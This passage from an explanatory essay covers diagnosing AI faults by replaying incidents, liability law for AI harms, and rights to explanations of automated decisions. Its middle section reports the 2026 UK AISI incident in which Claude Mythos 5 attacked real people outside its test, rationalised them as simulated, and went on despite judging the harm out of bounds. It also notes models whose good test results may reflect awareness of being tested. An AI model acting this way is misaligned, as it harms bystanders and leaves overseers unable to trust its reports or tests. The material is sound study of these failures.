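If the bank's model refuses a nurse who is paid weekly, the ranking might show a batch of old files in which a clerk had entered weekly wages as monthly ones. The bank could correct the files and retrain the model. Retraining would also test whether those files caused the refusal, since the scores are approximate and a high-ranking example may not have mattered. Yijun Pan and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to find unsafe examples in finetuning data, and models retrained without those examples were safer. The usual alternative, a filter that checks every example,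 works well for categories of harm that someone has thought to list.

### Replaying an incident

Investigators can also look for a cause by replaying the situation in which the fault occurred and changing the information given to the model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards off, when the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

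In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as part of the simulation. If it was mistaken, the fix would be to give models clearer information about their surroundings. But when UK AISI first reported the incident in August, it could not say to what extent the model believed the scenario was fictional.

The institute's inquiry followed in October. A model working on a long task regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before a key action and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up the responses to its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing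 would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for its behavior. When the investigators added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. They still found this worrying, although they noted that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt. The 16 additions are harder to interpret individually because the investigators combined them at random and reported how the number of additions affected the results.

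Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, all of which supported the view that the target was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the target was itself an AI because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. They suspect that Anthropic's safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't test this without details of the training, and they relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves.

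Anthropic had more access and reached a similar view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the UK incident, and three in Anthropic's own tests, to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In July, Anthropic had said that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After replaying its own incidents, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

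The replays suggested different repairs for different models. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence became unambiguous, so clearer information about the environment would do little to correct it. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model involved in another of the incidents, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed it to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer rules would help. Anthropic also examined the models' activations, which weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The replays provided stronger evidence and required no access to activations.

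Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. The problem did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a held-out test, so Anthropic made progress on the fault without finding where it came from.

It is less clear whether newer models have lost the fault. The UK investigators built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could exceed its instructions in a similar way. Mythos 5 did so fully in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise the scenarios as alignment tests, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about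 whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, so the fault may remain outside tests.

Both organisations have also made changes outside the models. The institute has improved its security, its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says these safeguards must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. These barriers are worth having whatever the cause turns out to be, but they don't change the model's tendency. When Mythos 5 held back in the UK scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so a more capable model with the same tendency might get further.

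### When a cause is worth finding

A cause is worth finding when the same fault keeps returning. If the bank converts weekly wages to monthly ones and complaints stop, it has little reason to look for the cause. But suppose the model then refuses people who are paid every two weeks, and later people with two employers. The bank could keep writing a new rule for each group, but if it found a shared cause, such as training data made up almost entirely of people with one monthly salary, it could fix all these errors at once and predict which other groups might be wrongly refused. It could find that cause in the data without examining the model's activations.

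Rare faults give a stronger reason to find the cause, because a repair is hard to check without it. Suppose the model fails only on applications with an unusual date format, which appears once in 10,000 files. If the bank doesn't know this, it needs about three million clean results from ordinary files to show that the failure now happens less than once in a million applications. If it knows the trigger, it can write 300 applications with that date format. If the model handles all of them correctly, the failure rate on such files is probably below 1%, or less than one in a million across all applications. This takes one ten-thousandth as many tests, but it doesn't check for failures with other triggers. An overseer might find the trigger by comparing failed cases, or by following a clue from the model's activations when there are too few failures to compare.

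The cause is also worth looking for when a repair might only hide the symptom. Retraining on good examples can restore a model with emergent misalignment, or recover abilities that a model has been concealing, without anyone locating the source. It is harder to establish whether the tendency has gone or now appears only in situations the training didn't cover. An explanation of the cause helps if it predicts what else should change. If the bank's model failed because of the misrecorded wages, correcting those records should also fix its decisions about weekly-paid applicants in branches that weren't part of the repair. If only the cases used for retraining improve, the bank has probably taught the model those cases without fixing the fault.

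Investigating the cause of a fault can usually wait until people are safe. OpenAI, for example, published its account of the likely causes only after the rollback. An overseer who has a sound earlier version of the model can restore it immediately and keep a copy of the faulty one to study.

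## Can liability be assigned without knowing why a system acted?

A developer can often fix a fault without finding its cause, but if the fault has hurt someone, a court has to decide who pays. If injured people first had to explain why an AI system acted as it did, the companies whose systems are least understood would be the safest from lawsuits.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an AI agent that controls the appliances in a home. While the resident is asleep, the agent switches on the stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. Suppose the logs show that the agent gave the command, but nobody can work out why. Whether the resident can get compensation then depends largely on the type of claim.

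### What a claimant has to prove

Every claim for compensation requires proof of an injury and its cause. In the simplest sense, the cause of this fire is easy to prove, because the logs show that the agent switched on the stove. American law has four main types of claim, which differ in what else the resident must prove.

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, where the risk stays high even when people take reasonable care, as *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) explains. A court applying the rule to an AI agent wouldn't need to know why the agent acted, but it is unlikely to consider a kitchen assistant abnormally dangerous.

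The resident could instead claim that the agent is a defective product. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a stove with a loose wire, and the manufacturer is then strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was careful. But every copy of a trained model has the same weights, so the resident would probably have to allege a defect in the design. American judges used to apply strict liability to design defects too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that influential guidance from 1998 replaced this with a test that is closer to negligence and weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The resident might argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation before switching on a burner. An engineer can show that asking would have prevented the fire, even without knowing why the agent gave the command.

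Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The resident has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. Most of the evidence would come from the company's test results, internal messages and safety procedures.

For an intentional wrong, such as battery or fraud, someone must have wanted the result or known that it was substantially certain to follow. If an engineer programmed the agent to start fires, the engineer's messages might prove that intent, but the agent's activations would not reveal it.

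| Type of claim | What the resident must prove, besides the injury and its cause | Does the agent's reasoning matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous | No |
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have been safer | Only if it helps to identify that design |
| Negligence | The company was careless and the harm was foreseeable | Sometimes, as evidence of what the company could have foreseen |
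| Intentional wrong | Someone wanted the harm or knew it was substantially certain | Only if the law attributes the agent's aims to a person or company |

### Inferring negligence from an accident

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool. He couldn't say what anyone in the warehouse had done wrong. The court ruled for him because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, the claimant has to show that such accidents don't normally happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, and that the claimant was not to blame. The defendant can still offer evidence that they were careful.

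A court can infer carelessness from an accident without explaining the accident, but it needs some idea of how often careful people have such accidents. Suppose one in ten homes with a kitchen agent has one from a careless company. Careless companies' agents start 20 fires a year per ten million homes that use them, and careful companies' agents start one. Carelessness then accounts for 2 of every 2.9 fires, or 69%, which is enough in a civil court that requires it only to be more likely than not. If careful companies' agents start five fires instead of one, the figure drops to 31%, and a resident suing over a fire would lose.

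Judges know from ordinary life that barrels rarely fall on people. They have no such experience with AI agents, and even a careful developer can't rule out rare failures by testing. *Res ipsa loquitur* may therefore help the resident less than it helped the man in Liverpool, unless someone collects figures on how often these agents fail.

Product law offers a way around this difficulty by holding manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in it. The majority inferred that the bottling company had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that the company should pay, but argued that it should be liable even without negligence, because a manufacturer can guard against such accidents and spread their cost in ways a waitress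 cannot. California adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and European law followed in 1985.

### The European Union's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company made it. The firm that puts its brand on the kitchen agent is therefore responsible for it, whoever trained the model.

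The resident must prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and appear in a text from the Council of the European Union, if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm.

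A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
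- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction, and a stove that turns on by itself seems similar. If the resident establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such defects, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

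Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. The resident could rely on reports of similar fires, or ask an expert to run the same agent repeatedly in a simulated kitchen.

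The company can rebut all these presumptions. If its records show that a child in the house sent the command, it may escape liability. An explanation is therefore more useful to the company than to the resident, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep good logs and perhaps to study their models. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. How it will apply to AI is unclear. A company might argue that nobody could have found this particular fault, and the resident might reply that everyone knew such agents sometimes do dangerous things.

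The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover money lost without any such damage, and it wouldn't help an applicant whom our bank's model wrongly refused. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

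The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

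Harm during testing may be one gap in the new product rules, which don't apply if a manufacturer proves that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service. A European victim of an unreleased model that escaped its test might therefore have to prove carelessness under national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects this possible gap to recent incidents with AI agents.

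### Bathaee's argument that opacity defeats intent and causation

Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that opaque AI would leave much of the law unable to function. The paper starts from the evidence courts normally use, such as people's emails and memos and their answers when lawyers question them about their reasons. An opaque model provides nothing comparable, and its designers may not have known what it would do.

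Bathaee gives several examples of how this could protect people from liability:

- A firm tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to manipulate the market. The firm never intended any manipulation.
- A dominant software company uses AI to remove features that slow its product down, and the AI removes one that a rival depends on. Nobody can tell whether the aim was better performance or harm to the rival.
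- An investment fund buys shares on the advice of an AI system, then learns that the company lied about its research. To win a fraud case, the fund has to show that it relied on the lie, but it can't say whether the system gave the lie any weight.

He sees a similar problem with negligence because it covers only foreseeable harm. If a system's creator can't foresee what it will do, a reasonable person can't either.

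Bathaee separates "strong" black boxes, where no experiment can reveal which inputs mattered, from "weak" ones, where experiments can at least rank the inputs roughly. This distinction undermines some of his examples. If the fund kept a copy of its system, an expert could run it with and without the false statement and see whether it still recommended the shares. He accepts that a saved copy would help with a weak black box. Many systems in use today are weak black boxes, including our bank's loan model, since paired tests can show which details change its decisions. An agent's surroundings may be harder to recreate, but recreating them doesn't require explaining the model's computation.

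Bathaee prefers a sliding scale of liability to either transparency requirements, which might ban the most capable systems, or strict liability, which would punish companies for harms they could not predict or prevent. Under his approach, when AI only advises a person, courts should focus on what that person intended and could foresee. When AI acts alone, it should be easier for claimants to establish liability, especially if the system is opaque and the company has done little to limit or supervise it.

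### Replies to Bathaee

Law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, see less need for new tests, because the law already deals with entities that have no intentions of their own, such as corporations. They recommend two familiar methods. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intentions and ask whether the people who built and used it took reasonable care. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, a court can ask whether the developer tested the system properly and built in reasonable safeguards, since it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot was malicious.

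Ayres and Balkin also explain why this would be fair. The law often requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect freedom. People might avoid legitimate criticism of politicians, for example, if any honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Software has no such freedom to protect, and companies should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program.

Their approach works well for compensation but less well for punishment. Much of criminal law depends on whether someone meant to cause harm or was careless, and an intention that a court merely presumes is a weak basis for the heavier penalty that intentional harm carries. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with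 goals and formed strategies. Courts that used these factors would have more reason to examine how a system behaves under changed conditions, as the UK investigators did when they replayed the Mythos 5 incident.

Abungu responds that a developer only has to foresee that an autonomous agent might injure someone through a malfunction, misuse or badly aligned goals, not that it will misread a particular message and switch on a particular burner. Abungu wants American courts to use such broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, and to examine the details when they decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, two other legal scholars whom Abungu discusses, also think it is enough to foresee the general type of harm.

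*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) partly supports Bathaee by arguing that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour. But developers who have test results and reports of earlier accidents don't have to rely on instinct. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had imagined an AI agent attacking computers outside its test.

Abungu's moral argument is more open to dispute. He says that developers often choose performance over interpretability, so they shouldn't benefit in court from the resulting opacity. But there may be no interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. The argument is stronger against the company's decision to put an opaque model in charge of a stove, because the company could certainly have avoided that.

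Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, want courts to examine design decisions more often. Judges already do this in product liability cases, where they consider how a product could have been designed differently. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, notes that courts can order companies to reveal secrets and can call experts to explain complicated systems. These measures don't resolve cases where even experts can't explain the system.

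Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that the main difficulty is that many people contribute to the harm. One company may have trained the kitchen agent's model, another adapted it, and a third made the stove. The EU directive lets the resident recover the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company can then seek a share from the others. The resident can therefore get paid before anyone knows which part failed, though the companies may still need to find out to divide the cost.

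### Outcomes and reasons in discrimination law

American discrimination law includes rules about outcomes and rules about reasons. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a power company could not require a high-school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs, because these requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones and had no proven connection to doing the work. The requirements were unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate. This is an example of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

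Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The worker must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Workers normally have to say which practice causes the disparity, but if the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception suits neural networks well, although Congress did not have them in mind.

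Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A claimant can also prove part of this claim from decisions. In a 2020 case about gay and transgender workers, the Supreme Court explained that an employer acts because of sex if changing the worker's sex would have changed the decision. A paired test makes that comparison directly. But a claimant may also have to show that the employer intended to discriminate, and an employer that bought a biased model may not have known about the bias.

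Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through software that Workday sells for screening applicants. He sued the company, alleging that its system discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, to continue.

The constitutional rule for government decisions is stricter. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), challengers have had to prove a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect. Bathaee imagines a judge who follows an AI system trained on decades of biased sentencing decisions. The system might give longer sentences to people from certain postcodes, most of whom are Black, though neither the judge nor the designer intended this. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not solve this problem, which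 Bathaee presents as one of opacity. The explanation might show exactly how postcodes affect sentences without providing evidence that any person wanted to discriminate.

The federal government has recently turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November the federal consumer-finance regulator proposed removing it from the rules on lending, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

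The order did not repeal the 1991 law, so workers can still sue. States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. But if our bank's applicants can no longer bring claims based on outcomes, they will have to rely more on claims about reasons, which are much harder to prove when a model makes the decision.

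### How liability changes what companies do

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and a court doesn't have to tell them how. Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $100,000. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution. A company with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $10,000, and it won't spend the $40,000.

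The chance that victims can prove their case matters in the same way. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth its cost to the company if

*q* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*H*, *A*) > *C*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, *H* is the size of the harm, *A* is the company's assets, *C* is the cost of the precaution and *q* is the chance that a victim wins. If only 30% of victims can prove their case, the precaution would save even the rich company only $30,000, so the company skips it. Opacity can therefore weaken the incentive that liability creates, and the EU's presumptions can restore some of that incentive without making the system easier to understand.

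Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has been careful and pays nothing, while one that doesn't must pay for the harm. If victims can always prove their case, the precaution removes the company's entire 2% risk of having to pay. That is worth $200,000 to the rich company and $20,000 to the small one, so the small company still skips it. But any company with more than $2 million would take the precaution, compared with only those with more than $4 million under strict liability. This advantage disappears if the court can't tell that a reasonable company would have taken the precaution, which may happen often with new technology.

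Companies can take some precautions against behaviour they can't predict, although Bathaee would object that they can't. They can't guard against a specific fault they haven't foreseen, but they can test their agents for longer, limit what the agents control, or release them to a few homes first. They can also decide that a product isn't ready, and strict liability gives them a reason to hold it back even when no court would call the release careless.

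### Where incentives fail

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after something goes wrong. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread or hard to trace. Shavell expected many activities to need both.

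Advanced AI seems to be one of them. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic could do more damage than any company could pay for. The developer would have little financial reason to care whether the damage was ten times its assets or a thousand times. Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence law for AI, notes that American developers face little regulation before release, so for now much of the pressure on them to be careful comes from liability.

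Weil has proposed making liability cover catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, by having a company whose smaller accident comes to court pay extra damages for the disaster its conduct could have caused. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents that each do $1 million of damage, there will be one disaster costing $100 billion, of which the company could pay only $10 billion. To cover the other $90 billion, a court would add $90 million to the damages for each smaller accident. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, and strict liability for developing and deploying the most dangerous systems.

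American courts might resist such awards, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and these would be 90 times. The figure of one in 1,000 would also be little more than a guess. To improve it, the court would need to know whether the small accident came from a tendency that could lead to a disaster. The extra damages should be small if an agent attacked a website because someone had typed the wrong address, but much larger if it attacked because it ignores any evidence that would stop it from finishing a task. Knowing why the system acted would therefore matter a great deal, though replaying the incident might reveal enough.

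### What insurers can and can't price

Compulsory insurance could give small companies the incentive they lack. If the company with $1 million had to insure against the full $10 million, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected costs by $100,000. The insurer could then offer a discount larger than the precaution's $40,000 cost. But it would have to check that the company had taken the precaution, or every customer would claim the discount.

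Insurers don't need to know how something works to insure it. They priced life insurance long before anyone understood most diseases, because they had records of how many people died at each age. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A policy of this type can pay out when a system makes more errors than its developer promised, so neither side has to explain the errors.

The more serious problem is that AI failures may happen together. An insurer might cover 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $13 million. If the customers all use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

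In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the opacity of AI makes it hard to settle what was foreseeable and what caused a loss, so insurers can't easily tell which of their customers will have to pay. Clearer liability rules would help, even if the models became no easier to understand.

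### Fines, incident reports and audits in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do some of what liability can't. The strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents even if nobody sues.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
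|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California and Illinois also require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

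The fines are a weak incentive on their own. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the planned maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue.

The reports could be more useful than the fines. In Illinois, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did, which is sensible because few companies could find out within 72 hours. The inquiry into the Mythos 5 incident took months. A record of many incidents would give insurers and judges information they currently lack about how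 often certain failures happen. It would also make it harder for a developer to call the next one unforeseeable.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as compliance audits, so the auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations, not how its models reach their outputs. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and injured people can't sue under it. BillTrack50 notes that some of the information companies submit will be exempt from public-records requests. The resident with the burned kitchen may therefore never learn that the state already had reports of similar fires.

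## Is a person affected by a decision owed the model's actual reasons?

An injured person can often win compensation without learning why an AI system acted, but other laws entitle people to reasons. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and people in the European Union can demand an explanation of many automated decisions. Whether such a duty requires insight into the model depends on what people want the reasons for.

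### Why people want reasons

If our loan applicant wants to correct a mistake, they mainly need to see their data. If the bank recorded a debt of $18,000 as $81,000, the applicant can spot the error without knowing anything about the model. The bank can then run the corrected application through the model to find out whether the error affected the decision.

An applicant who wants a different outcome next time needs to know which changes would lead to approval. The bank can find that out by testing too.

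Someone who wants to contest the decision may need more. An applicant who suspects their nationality counted against them has to find out whether it made a difference. Paired tests can show this, but the applicant has only one decision and no access to the model, so the bank, a regulator or a court has to run them.

Finally, people may want reasons as a matter of respect, even if they can't change anything. They want a justification, and Krishnan argued that a trace of the model's arithmetic would not provide one. The bank might say it refused an application because people with this much debt often fail to repay. But if the model refused it because of a misread date, that explanation is false, however sensible it sounds. The reason has to be both a good one and true of this decision. If the bank truthfully tells applicants that their debt made the difference, and explains why it cares about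 debt, it has arguably shown them all the respect that giving reasons can show.

### American notices of refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, it has also entitled applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

Some lenders use algorithms so complex that they can't identify the reasons for their credit decisions. In its guidance *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that the law doesn't allow lenders to use such algorithms, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. A lender that explains its model through an approximation must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which the CFPB warned may not be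 possible for less interpretable models.

This requires much less than a mechanistic understanding of the model. Lenders must name the factors they actually scored, even one that puzzles the applicant, such as the age of a car, but they "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone. Our bank would have to disclose that debt was a principal reason, but not how the model processed the debt figure.

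Naming the right factors is easy with a traditional scorecard. Suppose the applicant gets 20 points for debt and 30 for credit history, while people who barely qualify average 45 for debt and 40 for credit history. The applicant is 25 points short on debt and 10 short on credit history, so debt comes first. The official commentary on the regulation describes this method, among others.

A language model doesn't award points, so the bank could instead replace the applicant's debt with a typical figure, see how much closer the model comes to approval, and repeat this for the other factors. This test needs only the model's outputs, but the result may be unclear. If lower debt or a longer credit history alone changes almost nothing, but the two together lead to approval, neither factor is the main one and the bank should list both. The bank shouldn't simply copy the model's written reasons into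 the notice, since they may omit whatever swayed the decision.

The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but it did not single out this document. It also called the withdrawals "not necessarily final". The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation that requires accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue. But the CFPB announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, so a lender that gives vague or inaccurate reasons now has less to fear from the agency.

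### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different decision. These explanations don't describe the model.

Suppose our applicant earns $42,000 a year. The bank resubmits the application with an income of $58,000, and the model approves it. The bank then keeps halving the range:

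| Income tried | Decision |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | Approve |
| $46,000 | Refuse |
| $48,000 | Approve |
| $47,000 | Approve |
| $46,500 | Refuse |

After six tests, using only the model's outputs, the bank can tell the applicant that an income of $47,000 would have been enough. The method assumes that more income never hurts an applicant, which isn't always true of language models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, treated one janitor's high income as a possible sign of fraud. The bank should therefore also test some smaller increases in income.

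With several factors, someone has to define "smallest". Wachter and her colleagues look for the altered application *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

*x* is the original application, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered one and *y′* is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises any gap between these two outputs, and *λ* sets how heavily. The second term, *d*, measures how much the application has changed. It divides the change in each factor by that factor's typical spread among applicants, then adds up the results.

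Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by $10,000 and debts by $4,000, and that the model would also have approved the applicant with $3,000 less debt. The raise of $5,000 has a distance of 0.5 and the debt reduction a distance of 0.75, so the formula selects the raise. But the applicant might have $3,000 in savings and no prospect of a raise. The most useful explanation is the change that is easiest for this applicant, and the bank rarely knows which one that is. Rudin (2018) makes this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The bank could reduce the problem by offering several options.

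Counterfactuals can also mislead people about what will happen if they follow the advice. The test changed only the applicant's income, but the applicant might get the extra $5,000 by changing jobs, and the model might then reject them because they had been in the new job for only two months. The bank might also have replaced the model by then.

A more serious problem is that a true counterfactual can conceal discrimination. If the model would have approved the same application at $41,000 under a different name, it is still true that this applicant would have succeeded with $47,000, and the bank could send that explanation without mentioning the name. Wachter and her colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias. Counterfactuals help an applicant plan a new application, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether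 to contest the original decision.

### European rights to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, according to the judgment published by the legal database BAILII, so that information could hardly have been the reason for the refusal.

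The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company must provide this explanation however complex its system is. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because people must be able to understand the explanation well enough to challenge the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of the ruling, suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual might therefore be enough, although national courts will decide that case by case.

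An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's own, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't give her a general right to all of this. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This compromise is sensible because it lets someone other than the company check whether the explanation is true.

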